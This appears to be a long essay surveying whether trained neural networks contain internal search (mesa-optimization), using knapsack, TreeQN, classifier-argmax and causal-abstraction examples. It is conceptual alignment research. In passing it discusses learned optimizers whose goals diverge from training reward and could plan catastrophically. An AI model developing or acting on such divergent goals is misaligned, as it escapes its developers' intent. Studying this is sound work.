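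In Millidge's chess example, a program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player would have to train on millions of games. With more computation, the tree-search program can keep improving its choice of move in any position. The amortized player's performance in unfamiliar positions depends on how well its training generalizes.

Stored heuristics and control processes overlap, and one commenter described present machine learning systems as "very controller-y", but the two aren't the same. A thermostat is a controller that needs no training, and a network that outputs a move from a single chess diagram can use stored heuristics but has no feedback to steer by.

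Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. In AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, a learned network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions, and a tree search uses these suggestions and estimates. People seem to combine the two similarly, acting automatically in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and hard. The summary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

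The important question for the 2019 definition is whether amortized training can produce a network that does direct optimization internally. Like NicholasKees and janus, Millidge thinks a powerful search would be hard to fit into one forward pass, but he is "fairly uncertain" about this. One commenter thought even this was too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and that language models imitate goal-seeking people well enough to suggest something close to search. Another replied that heuristics could produce the same behaviour with so much training.

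*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives a more general argument for heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a bias towards short programs favours search, but a short program can take a long time to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, and it is very slow. People like short programs because they are easy to write, whereas training has to find the best weights for a network with fixed computing resources. In the essay's illustration, these are 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Every candidate that the network evaluates uses some of these resources, which it could have used for better heuristics.

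The essay lists several exceptions. The argument doesn't apply to control, so a network could still learn to steer towards a goal. In randomized mazes there may be no shortcuts to learn, in which case search adds little overhead and a bias towards simplicity could be enough to favour it. Evolved designs had to fit into a small genome, which favoured compact procedures, and future training methods might have a similar bottleneck.

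*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) derives a related limit for idealized, infinitely wide transformers. They cannot learn an algorithm that handles a task at every size if the computation they can do grows strictly more slowly with input size than the computation the task requires. This supports the premise that computation is scarce, but the limit applies equally to heuristics and searches that require a lot of computation.

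### The grandmaster and the knapsack

A network can combine search with heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a "messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities. It gives the analogy of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably has no time to search a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of play, including many games in which there was time to search. The move therefore approximates the result of an optimization process that the grandmaster isn't running at that moment. With more time, a strong player looks ahead but skips familiar sequences.

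The writers give several reasons to expect the same of networks. Few tasks require an open-ended search. A forward pass has a limited number of steps, and a network with $n$ layers that could only do $n$ steps of Monte Carlo tree search would probably do better with heuristics. But they do expect networks to contain pieces of search, because the residual stream could let a network simulate an action in one layer and evaluate it in a later one. They consider it meaningless to ask whether a transformer "truly" optimizes, since even an attention layer or a sparse linear regression does under a loose enough definition.

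The point about layers may be too pessimistic. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes transformers that explore a graph one move at a time and check before each move what they can reach from there. Each additional layer doubles how far ahead they can check. But these transformers are mathematical constructions, and the paper notes that large trained models appear to do a more approximate search guided by heuristics.

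*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also makes a testable prediction about the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 4 kilograms, item A weighs 3 and is worth 12, and items B and C each weigh 2 and are worth 7. A simple heuristic is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram. This selects A, which leaves no room for B or C and gives a total of 12, while B and C together would fit and be worth 14.

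*Dynamic programming* reliably finds the best set by building a table. Let $dp_{i,c}$ be the highest value obtainable from the first $i$ items with capacity $c$. For an item of weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$ that fits, the procedure compares leaving it out with putting it in:

$$dp_{i,c} = \max\big(dp_{i-1,c},\ dp_{i-1,c-w_i} + v_i\big)$$

| Items considered | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ |
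|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 14 |

The last entry compares 12, the best value without C, with 7 + 7. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks trained on small problems of this kind will use heuristics that share some features with dynamic programming and the recursive solution, rather than rediscovering either one. A commenter disagreed, expecting any network with more layers than the maximum weight to use dynamic programming, and shallower ones perhaps to use an approximate version. One of the writers said that finding dynamic programming would change their view "quite a bit".

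In *KNARsack*, the closest later test, Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) trained graph neural networks, which pass messages between the points of a graph, on knapsack problems with up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16. One network learned only from the correct answers. It found the best set of items 38.5% of the time at the largest size it had trained on, but never with 32 items and a capacity of 32. Another system also had to learn the dynamic programming table. Its best fully neural version found the best set 90% and 51% of the time on the same two tests, but never with 64 items and a capacity of 64.

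These results fit the prediction, since a network that had discovered dynamic programming from the answers alone should have done better on larger problems. The answer-only network did not obviously lack time, because it ran for twice as many rounds as there were items. But Požgaj and colleagues measured its performance without looking for the algorithm inside it, and an imprecise version of dynamic programming could also fail on larger tables. They did find signs of a shortcut in another network, which had to read the solution off a finished table and needed only the items' weights to do so. When they also gave it the items' values, it did worse on larger problems, apparently because it was predicting the solution from the values and had not learned to follow the table.

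Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, examined a transformer that solves a related problem, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The transformer builds tours of 100 cities, one city at a time, and comes within about 1% of the best length. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded to cities on the outer boundary, some to dense clusters, and some to lines dividing the map into regions. These look like parts of geometric heuristics, but Narad and colleagues call their evidence mainly correlational and did not test whether the features affect the choice of city.

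Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, trained probes on three such solvers to distinguish connections that belong to the best tour from those that look good only because the next city is close. The probes did no better than chance on the solvers' initial representations, but on later ones they ranked the right connection higher more than 80% of the time. So the solvers compute more than which city is nearest. Either a search or a good set of stored heuristics would explain this.

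Another part of the prediction is that networks won't solve path-finding problems by repeating one procedure, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Spectral Journey* (2025) supports it with a transformer that finds shortest paths using distances between its learned representations. But the paper also cites a six-layer model by Brinkmann and colleagues that finds paths in trees by repeating a step from layer to layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that small transformers can learn to search a graph if trained on the right distribution of examples.

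The strongest claim against the heuristics view comes from *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference presentation about a network that learned to plan through reinforcement learning. The presenters say they can identify the network's plans and its model of each move's consequences, and they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". They are less sure how it scores its options, and claim only to have found "sort of a value function".

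### The steps that make up a search

If networks mix heuristics with pieces of search, researchers may do better to look for the pieces. These vary a good deal from one algorithm to another. Some algorithms generate many random options and keep the best, gradient descent keeps changing a single option, and binary search begins with the whole space and discards half of it at a time. An algorithm can search over actions, over outcomes from which it then works backwards, or over points in between, such as a bottleneck in a maze. At each round, it may take one or more of these steps:

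| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | New options appear | A* expands a point |
| Eliminating | Some options drop out | DENDRAL rejects a molecule whose spectrum doesn't fit |
| Evaluating | Options receive scores | A chess program rates a position |
| Comparing | Options receive a ranking but no scores | A player prefers one position to another |
| Modifying | An option changes | Gradient descent adjusts a weight |
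| Merging | Fewer options replace several and keep their properties | A planner treats all routes over a bridge as one |
| Splitting | Several options replace fewer | The planner separates those routes again |
| Thinking | The options stay the same but the view of the problem changes | A player recognizes a familiar endgame |
| Rearranging | The options change order or grouping | A* sorts its frontier |
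| Selecting | Later steps use only some options, or the search ends with one | A* takes the point with the lowest score |

These steps can overlap. Merging two options, for example, can have the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other, so two correct descriptions of the same network could list different steps.

A definition that allowed for all the combinations would describe search roughly as a process that uses its input and background knowledge to form initial sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly derives new sets from them, and stops when it has chosen one action. This is too broad to be useful for inspecting a network. Even Gauss–Jordan elimination comes close to meeting it, since the first equation restricts the possible pairs of numbers to a line and the second restricts them to a point. The definition also doesn't mention an objective,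 so a process could meet it without having one overall goal.

A narrower definition would tell researchers what to look for, but they might then miss the kind of search a network has learned. Individual steps such as evaluating or eliminating are easier to define and so perhaps easier to find. Finding one step would not show that the network performs the others, because a network can evaluate its current position without generating alternatives, much as a grandmaster can judge a position at a glance.

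## The objection that every classifier with an argmax is a search

An ordinary image classifier seems to perform every step that the generate-and-evaluate definition asks for. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and its earlier layers have reduced one photograph to two features, 2 for pointed ears and 1 for a long muzzle. The last layer has a pair of weights for each label: (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, 1) for fox. It multiplies each weight by the matching feature and adds the results:

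$$\text{cat: } 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 1 = 2, \qquad \text{dog: } 0\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 1, \qquad \text{fox: } 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 3$$

Argmax then returns "fox". The objection goes:

1. A system searches if it has several candidates, scores them against an objective and selects by score.
2. The three labels are candidates, because the network could return any of them.
3. The logits are scores, and the objective is how well a label fits the photograph.
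4. Argmax selects the label with the highest score.
5. Therefore the classifier searches.

The same argument works for a spam filter, or for the mouse in the corridor. But Hubinger and colleagues gave image classifiers as an example of networks that do not, in general, perform optimization themselves. If the argument is sound, their definition includes classifiers they wanted to exclude. The terms "internally" and "explicitly represented" in their definition don't obviously help, since the logits and the weights that produce them are all numbers inside the network.

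Setting a minimum amount of search doesn't help either. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, compared with about 3.2 for the small TreeQN. Any threshold low enough to include that TreeQN also includes the classifier.

The essay *Deliberation Everywhere* comes close to accepting that every classifier with an argmax is a search. It divides deliberation into proposing options, promoting some over others, and acting on the result. It says that networks that choose from a fixed list of actions fit this pattern "in a very basic way", and that one could make a similar case for a classifier that selects one category at its last stage. Yet it also says that most predictive systems produce a single idea and never evaluate an alternative, which describes an image classifier equally well.

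### The sham objective

A broader argument does without labels and logits. Take any function $f$ and define the objective

$$S_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $S_f(x, y)$ be 1 if $y = f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Then $f(x) = \arg\max_y S_f(x, y)$ for every input $x$. A pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 therefore maximizes a score that is 1 if the output is 5 and 0 otherwise.

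Hubinger and colleagues use the same device when they give a bottle cap a behavioral objective that is 1 if the cap does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. But their definition of an optimizer concerns internal structure, and Hubinger called it "very mechanistic" on AXRP. He also mentioned an alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system when that helps predict its behavior. The calculator has no $S_f$ inside it, so it isn't a searcher just because it can be described with such an objective.

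Someone could build a program that does contain $S_f$. It would compute $f(x)$, go through all the possible outputs, give 1 to the one that matches and 0 to the rest, and return the output with the highest score. This program would generate, score and select, but it would have to compute the answer "fox" before it could give "fox" a score of 1. So although a search can compute any function, it doesn't follow that everything that computes a function is searching.

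The animal classifier is harder to dismiss. If we remove "fox" from its list, it returns "cat", because "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 1. The same change to the sham program leaves "cat" and "dog" tied at zero. The classifier's scores therefore contain a ranking that did not come from the answer.

### Attention, regression and next-token prediction

An attention layer, one of the two loose cases of search in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, scores its inputs much as the classifier scores its labels. Each head computes a vector called a query at the current position and compares it with a vector called a key at each position it can read. If the query is (2, 1) and three positions have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 3, just as in the classifier. (Real heads also divide the scores by a constant.) The head then applies the *softmax* function, which turns scores into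 positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\frac{(e^2,\ e^1,\ e^3)}{e^2 + e^1 + e^3} \approx (0.24,\ 0.09,\ 0.67)$$

About two thirds of what the head passes on comes from the third position. The writers do see a resemblance to search here, because attention reduces a large set of options to a much smaller one according to some objective, and the MLP can then work on what remains.

Attention never discards anything, since even the worst match keeps a weight of 0.09, but neither does the weighted average that Farquhar and colleagues used in TreeQN. Its weights also come from a softmax, so two branches worth 5 and 3 give a combined value of 4.76 instead of the maximum, 5. A better reason to deny that attention is a search is that a position in a text isn't a possible output or plan. This depends on the task, though. If a model has to repeat a name from earlier in the text, picking the name's position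 amounts to picking the output.

Sparse linear regression, the other case, fits an equation to data while keeping most of its coefficients at zero. It looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\lVert t - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $t$ the values to predict, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large coefficients. Fitting the equation is plausibly a search, and this is no embarrassment to the 2019 definition, which counts learning algorithms as optimizers. Once fitted, the equation only multiplies new inputs by fixed coefficients. Regression therefore raises a problem about classifiers only if one confuses training them with using them.

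Language models are a larger example of the argmax case. A commenter in a discussion of search in neural networks argued that these models already evaluate every token at every step and choose the most probable one. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost 16 bits of information. The post's writer replied that the model outputs a probability distribution over tokens, so a search would have to compare whole distributions, which the model doesn't need to do to produce one. The program that runs the model picks the token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case there is no argmax.

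The same reply works for the animal classifier. The classifier outputs one list, (2, 1, 3), and never compares it with another list. On this view, premise 2 is false because "cat", "dog" and "fox" are parts of one output, not three candidates. But the reply also works for a network that generates three plans internally, predicts how each would turn out and outputs a score for each. That network also produces only one list, yet almost everyone would say that it searches.

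### Four borderline systems

A revised definition should exclude the animal classifier and include TreeQN, the 2019 paper's most concrete example. It also has to classify systems between these two sensibly.

- A *Q-network* estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the standard design, DQN, convolutional layers turn the screen into a vector and the final layer produces one value per action. A program then takes the action with the highest value. If we rename the labels "left", "right" and "jump", the animal classifier becomes a tiny Q-network with exactly the same arithmetic. Hubinger and colleagues evidently don't count its argmax as enough, since they treat a DQN that *learned* TreeQN's algorithm as a further possibility.
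- A *nearest-neighbour matcher* stores labeled examples and returns the label of the one closest to the input. Suppose it stores a cat at (3, 0), a dog at (0, 3) and a fox at (2, 2). The squared distances from our photograph at (2, 1) are 2, 8 and 1, so it returns "fox". Computer scientists call this procedure nearest-neighbour search.
- An *energy-based model* computes a number $E(x, y)$ that is low when input $x$ and output $y$ go well together, and answers by minimizing $E(x, y)$ over $y$. The output can be one of three labels, but it can also be a whole image or sentence, with far too many possibilities to list.
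- *TreeQN* scores each available move by means of its built-in tree of predicted states.

### Moving the selection inside the network

The simplest fix to the definition is to require the network to select a candidate before the output layer. A classifier's argmax is usually part of the program around the network, and nothing in the network uses its result.

An early critic of the 2019 definition relied on a similar point. He described a small network trained to collect keys in a maze, which follows the wall until a key comes into view and then heads for the key. He said the only selection happens at the last stage, where a max function picks from the output layer, and everything before that is a simple heuristic, even though the network might look to an observer as if it searches for ways to get more keys. He considered the max too trivial to count as search, whereas according to the objection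 it is what makes a classifier meet the definition.

This repair excludes the classifier and the Q-network. It admits a nearest-neighbour matcher that selects an example and then looks up its label, and an energy-based model if the minimizer is part of the network. TreeQN passes at a depth of two, because it combines the values of the possible second moves before it outputs a value for each first move. It fails at a depth of one, because it only adds a predicted reward and a predicted next value for each action, and a program outside the network chooses among them.

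This difference would be an odd basis for deciding whether TreeQN searches. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on the submarine game Seaquest, TreeQN scored 9,302 with a depth of one and 8,241 with a depth of two. An ordinary Q-network scored 3,465, and one with extra layers but no branches or reward predictions scored 3,575. In this game, then, the improvement over the Q-networks did not come from selection inside the network. In the box-pushing task, however, deeper trees learned faster and ended up performing better. Farquhar and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to separating the immediate reward from the value of the next state, which even the shallowest tree does.

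An engineer could also easily move the selection without changing anything important. If they added a layer to the animal classifier that translates the winning label into German, selection would come before the output layer and the classifier would count as a searcher. If they removed the last step of a real planner and let another program compare its plans' scores, the planner would no longer count as a searcher.

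### One scoring procedure for every candidate

In A* and DENDRAL, a single scoring procedure takes any candidate as its input. TreeQN likewise estimates the value of every predicted state with $V(z) = w \cdot z + b$, using the same $w$ and $b$ throughout the tree. An energy-based model passes each possible output to the same function $E$. The classifier, by contrast, has separate weights for each label, and no part of it takes a label such as "fox" as input. A definition of search could therefore require that the network apply one evaluation procedure to represented candidates.

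This is the most attractive repair, since it describes what an evaluation function is. The nearest-neighbour matcher causes trouble for it, however. The squared distance between an input $x$ and a stored example $p$ is

$$\lVert x - p \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,p \cdot x + \lVert p \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every example, so the closest example is the one with the highest value of $2\,p \cdot x - \lVert p \rVert^2$. This value is a logit, with $2p$ as the label's weights and $-\lVert p \rVert^2$ as a constant. Our cat, dog and fox get 3, −3 and 4, so the answer is again "fox". A matcher with one example per label is therefore a linear classifier with its arithmetic rearranged.

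The rearrangement also works in the other direction. We can describe the animal classifier as applying one procedure, multiplying and adding, to three stored vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We can call it an energy-based model with $E(x, y) = -w_y \cdot x$, where $w_y$ is the pair of weights for label $y$.

To exclude the classifier, we have to count a predicted state in the activations as a represented candidate, but not a stored row of weights. One reason to do so is that TreeQN computes its predicted states afresh for each screen, while the fox row stays the same for every photograph. But this distinction also excludes a matcher that keeps its examples in its weights, and it admits attention, which computes a new key for every position and compares each key with the query in the same way. It also assumes that we can tell which procedure a part of a network is running, which is a separate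 problem.

Even in TreeQN, shared weights don't guarantee a shared procedure. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the network can learn to use different parts of its vector space in different parts of the tree, so the same formula could do different things at different depths. They rescaled every state vector to length 1 to discourage this.

### Who supplies the candidates

The classifier's designers supplied the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox", so the classifier does not generate them. *Deliberation Everywhere* makes the same point about networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. The options are copies of the available actions, hand-written code makes the final choice, and training usually supplies only the evaluation in between. This suggests that a definition of search should require a set of candidates that the architecture does not fix.

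The classifier and the Q-network fail this test, but so does TreeQN. With three actions and a depth of two, it considers the same nine action sequences on every screen. Its predictions about them change with the screen, but so do a Q-network's estimates. Attention passes easily because the number and content of the positions depend on the text. An energy-based model passes if its minimizer constructs promising outputs as it goes, and fails if it works through a fixed list. The matcher is a borderline case because one can add examples without redesigning it, but it compares every input with the same stored set.

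A rule that counts attention as search but excludes TreeQN is wrong. It would also exclude the standard example of generate-and-test, opening a safe by trying its million combinations, because those combinations are fixed before anyone tries one.

*Deliberation Everywhere* draws a more useful distinction between deliberation that designers hard-coded and deliberation that a system learned, and leaves open whether any AI system of its time had learned it. On this view, argmax may well complete a search, but the designers wrote that search. This is a good answer to the claim that every classifier is a mesa-optimizer, because the presence of argmax is not evidence of what training produced. The paper treats TreeQN's tree the same way, which seems right, since that tree is also hand-built.

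Whether a system contains a search doesn't depend on who built it. A hand-written search also doesn't make a system safe. In a Q-network, the hand-written argmax picks the action with the highest learned score, so if training produced the wrong scores, it will select the wrong action.

### Scores that depend on consequences

We could exclude classifiers by requiring that the scores depend on predicted consequences. A move in a game changes what happens next, while labeling a photograph "fox" doesn't affect the animal in it. Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration of a network that optimizes is one that predicts the outcomes of possible plans. Another participant in these debates argued that the worry is about systems that optimize for consequences, since most functions are perfectly safe to optimize.

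Whether the Q-network meets the definition depends on how we read the word "depend". Its scores are estimates of future reward, fitted in training to the rewards that followed, but the network need not represent any future state. It could have learned to score "jump" highly on certain screens without any information about where the jump leads. If fitted estimates are enough, the definition admits the Q-network and excludes a classifier with identical arithmetic, so it no longer defines search by internal structure. If the network must represent the outcomes themselves, the Q-network fails, and so do the matcher and most energy-based models.

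TreeQN narrowly passes the strict version. Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trained trees and found that sensible action sequences sometimes scored higher than poor ones, but the agents often did not follow the branches they had scored highest. This doesn't prove that the branches weren't predictions, since a good planner also changes its plans when it gets new information, but it makes reading the tree as a set of futures doubtful.

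The strict version also excludes searches that involve no prediction. For example, a program that tries out sets of items for a knapsack only adds up their values and weights. DENDRAL meets the requirement only because it happened to test molecules by predicting their spectra. With this requirement, the definition describes planning, which may be what safety researchers care about most but is narrower than the 2019 definition, which allows a search over any "possible outputs".

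### Ruling out the sham

The sham objective $S_f$ is defined in terms of $f$, so scoring a candidate with it requires computing the answer first. The last repair is to require an objective that can be specified independently of the answer.

Energy-based models show why it matters whether a system can score candidates before it has found the best one. The energy $E(x, y) = (y - f(x))^2$ is lowest at $y = f(x)$, but the system has to compute $f(x)$ to score any $y$, so minimizing the energy only recovers a number it already has. With a different energy, such as one that measures how well a sentence fits an image, the system can score any sentence without already knowing which is best, and it finds the best one by minimizing the energy.

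However, the animal classifier passes. It can compute the score for "cat" without using the fact that "fox" will win, and "the probability that this label is correct" is a standard anyone can state without mentioning this network. The Q-network, the matcher and TreeQN pass too. So the repair rules out the sham objective but doesn't answer the argmax objection.

A stronger version of the definition would require the system to be retargetable, as handwritten searches are. With an energy-based model, one can add a penalty for long outputs to $E$ and minimize again. A Q-network is less flexible, because its values assume that the agent will keep maximizing the same reward afterwards. Suppose a mouse has been trained to find cheese and we now want it to avoid cheese. The action with the lowest value is the worst first step for a mouse that will then look for cheese, which may not be the best way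 to avoid it. Requiring retargetability separates the systems better, but we first have to find the objective in the network.

| Requirement | Classifier | Q-network | Nearest-neighbour matcher | Energy-based model | TreeQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection before the output layer | No | No | Yes | If the minimizer is inside the network | At a depth of two or more |
| One procedure for all represented candidates | If rows of weights count | If rows of weights count | If stored examples count | Yes | Yes |
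| Candidates not fixed by the architecture | No | No | If one can add examples | If the minimizer constructs them | No |
| Scores depend on predicted consequences | No | If fitted estimates count | No | Only if $E$ predicts outcomes | If its states are real predictions |
| Objective specifiable apart from the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless $E$ contains the answer | Yes |

A definition that requires one scoring procedure and also includes the strict requirement about consequences would admit TreeQN and exclude the classifier, but it would also exclude the knapsack program. Requiring several rounds of search is another possibility, but it also has problems.

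### Living with trivial searches

One can also accept that classifiers search in a trivial way, and ask which searches matter. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes roughly this position and focuses on whether a model can do the kind of optimization that could have catastrophic results. It describes a scale of systems. Near the bottom is a language model with a long context that reasons step by step, and further up is one that can also store plans in an external memory. At the top is a system that simulates large parts of the world and carries out whichever plan scores best in its simulations. The paper treats the ability to plan over long periods as the most important property, and an image classifier lacks it entirely.

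They also expect no clear point at which a model begins to optimize. They think GPT-2 optimized a little, GPT-3 a little more, and GPT-4 more still. If so, researchers have no simple test for optimization, but they can start measuring the ability while it is still weak.

*Deliberation Everywhere* shows how a broad definition can still be informative. When an ant colony looks for food, the proposals are the paths that workers take. The workers evaluate these paths by the food they find and promote the good ones by laying chemical trails. The essay finds a similar process in moss spreading up a tree and in climbing plants. Moss spreads more or less randomly, but a climbing plant's tendrils tend to grow upwards and towards light, and ants can smell food from a distance, so both make fewer useless attempts than moss does. The essay concludes that a deliberating system depends on good proposals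 as much as on good evaluation. The classifier clearly lacks this kind of guidance, because its proposals are the same three words for every photograph. The essay concedes that matching an algorithm to a system in this way involves somewhat arbitrary choices.

I think the deflationary reply is right about classifiers, but it costs the 2019 definition a good deal.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when trained networks will be optimizers. If an argmax is enough, every network that chooses from a list is an optimizer, and we can tell this without looking inside it. Their toy model would also lose its purpose, because it assumes that training must use some of its optimization power to produce run-time search. An argmax over 1,000 labels provides about ten bits of selection and uses almost none of that power, so every classifier would perform search regardless of what training favours.

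The objection mainly weakens the connection between search and goals. Search was supposed to be a sign of a coherent objective, but the animal classifier's objective is to return the label with the highest logit, and knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do with a photograph of a wolf. If this classifier counts as a search, finding a search in a network is no cause for alarm.

The reply also needs a criterion for which searches matter. If the ones that matter are those that could lead to catastrophe, researchers can't use them to predict catastrophe, because they would have to know a search was dangerous before they could classify it. Long-range planning is a better criterion, since researchers can look for predicted states in a network and check how far ahead they reach. But then researchers would be judging the network mainly by its predictions and their range, and the word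 "search" would add little.

The critic with the key-collecting network went further and proposed replacing the term "mesa-optimizer" with "malign generalization", which means that a system in a new situation does something so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. He noted that people seem to compare only three or four alternatives when deciding, and that most of the effort goes into coming up with those. If taking a max over a few options is too trivial to count as search in a network, it is not obvious why it should count in a person. One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the reward that shaped it, and wished for a term for this that did not mention optimizers.

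## When a network can be said to run a given algorithm

Even if everyone agreed on which algorithms count as searches, someone would still have to show that a particular network runs one of them. Philosophers call the relation between an algorithm and a physical system that runs it *implementation*. On the simplest account, a system implements an algorithm if we can map the system's states to the algorithm's states so that every physical change matches a step of the algorithm.

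### A rock that searches

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary objects meet this condition for practically any algorithm. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Suppose the rock's states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 are $s_1$ to $s_7$. If $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ and $s_7$ are labeled "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, and so runs a machine that alternates between states A and B. No state recurs, so the labels never conflict, and the same method works for any other sequence. With the labels "generate X", "score X", "generate Y", "score Y", "compare", "select Y" and "stop", the rock counts as performing a search. John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation,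 his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping captures only a *trace*, the states the machine goes through on one run. An algorithm also determines what would happen in other cases. If X had scored higher than Y, the search would have selected X, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Even the steps that did occur were unreliable, since a slightly different environment at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state with no label. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to hold for every transition in the algorithm's specification, whether or not it occurs on a given run.

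Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered by defending the weaker result that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of a given program. This result matters to the debate about whether running a program is enough for having a mind, but less for a neural network, because researchers can run the network on other inputs.

### The right answer for every input

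However, a system can give the right answer for every possible input without running the algorithm. Suppose a bag holds 4 kilograms, and each of three items weighs 1 to 4 kilograms and is worth 1 to 10, both in whole numbers. There are $(4 \times 10)^3 = 64{,}000$ such problems. One program solves them by trying all eight sets of items and keeping the most valuable set that fits. Another looks up each answer in a table of 64,000 stored answers. The two programs agree on every problem, but the second never compares sets of items.

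In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block made the same point about conversation. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A machine finds the stored conversations that begin with what its partner has typed so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It would converse sensibly about anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He called another version of the machine a "tree-searcher", since it follows branches of stored remarks and replies. But it just looks for the branch that matches the conversation, without scoring replies against each other.

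A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about intelligence, it doesn't apply to search, which the 2019 definition explicitly defines in terms of internal processes.

Chalmers found that requiring the right transitions for every input still doesn't exclude such cases. For example, a simple machine might output 0 for any number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Suppose the simple machine also has a record of all its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We can use the record to work out what state the prime-checker would be in and label the simple machine's states accordingly. The labels will be right for any input, so by this standard the simple machine checks for primes. Chalmers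 noted that a giant lookup table may likewise implement every machine with the same outputs.

He solved this by dividing the algorithm's state into parts, each of which must correspond to its own region of the physical system. In the bag program, one part might hold the value of the current set and another the best value so far. If we change one region and leave the other alone, the system must continue as the algorithm would with that combination of values. A record of inputs generally fails this test because mixing pieces of two records doesn't give the right next state.

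A system can still meet the requirement of separate parts trivially if every part records the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size. Chalmers thought that even this impossible machine should not count as running the algorithm. He suggested also requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out the details. He also suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict, because ordinary computers move values around in memory. But he warned that the requirement would become too weak if each part could be an arbitrary function of the whole system.

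### Swapping parts of the activations

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's idea into an account that researchers can test on networks. They describe both the algorithm and the network as *causal models*, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. In a network, the variables are individual activations. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the map covers,

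$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\text{network}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\text{algorithm}_{\omega(i)})$$

A network can be said to run a given algorithm when changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

In the stricter version, each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own set of activations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that first checks whether two inputs are equal. It computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The variable "these inputs match" is true when the two activations are equal, so neither activation represents the variable on its own.

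Researchers usually test this by swapping in some activations from another input (activation patching) and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network ran the algorithm. Suppose a mouse chooses between cheeses A and B, and we think its network runs the algorithm "score A, score B, choose the cheese with the higher score", where a cheese's score $s$ is its size minus its distance.

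- In the original run, A has size 9 and distance 3, so $s_A = 6$. B has size 5 and distance 1, so $s_B = 4$. The mouse chooses A.
- In the donor run, A has size 5 and distance 2, so $s_A = 3$. B has size 4 and distance 3, so $s_B = 1$. The mouse chooses A again.

If we put the donor's $s_A$ into the original run, the algorithm compares 3 with 4 and outputs B. This is a good test because neither run gives B by itself. Here is what happens in three networks that make the same choices on every ordinary input:

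| What the network computes | Original run | Donor run | After the swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$ and $s_B$ | 6 and 4 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 4 | B |
| Only $s_A - s_B$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| $s_A + s_B$ and $s_A - s_B$ | 10 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 7 and −1 | B |

The network that computes only the difference fails the test. Its activation is 2 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The network runs a different algorithm, which computes the difference and checks its sign.

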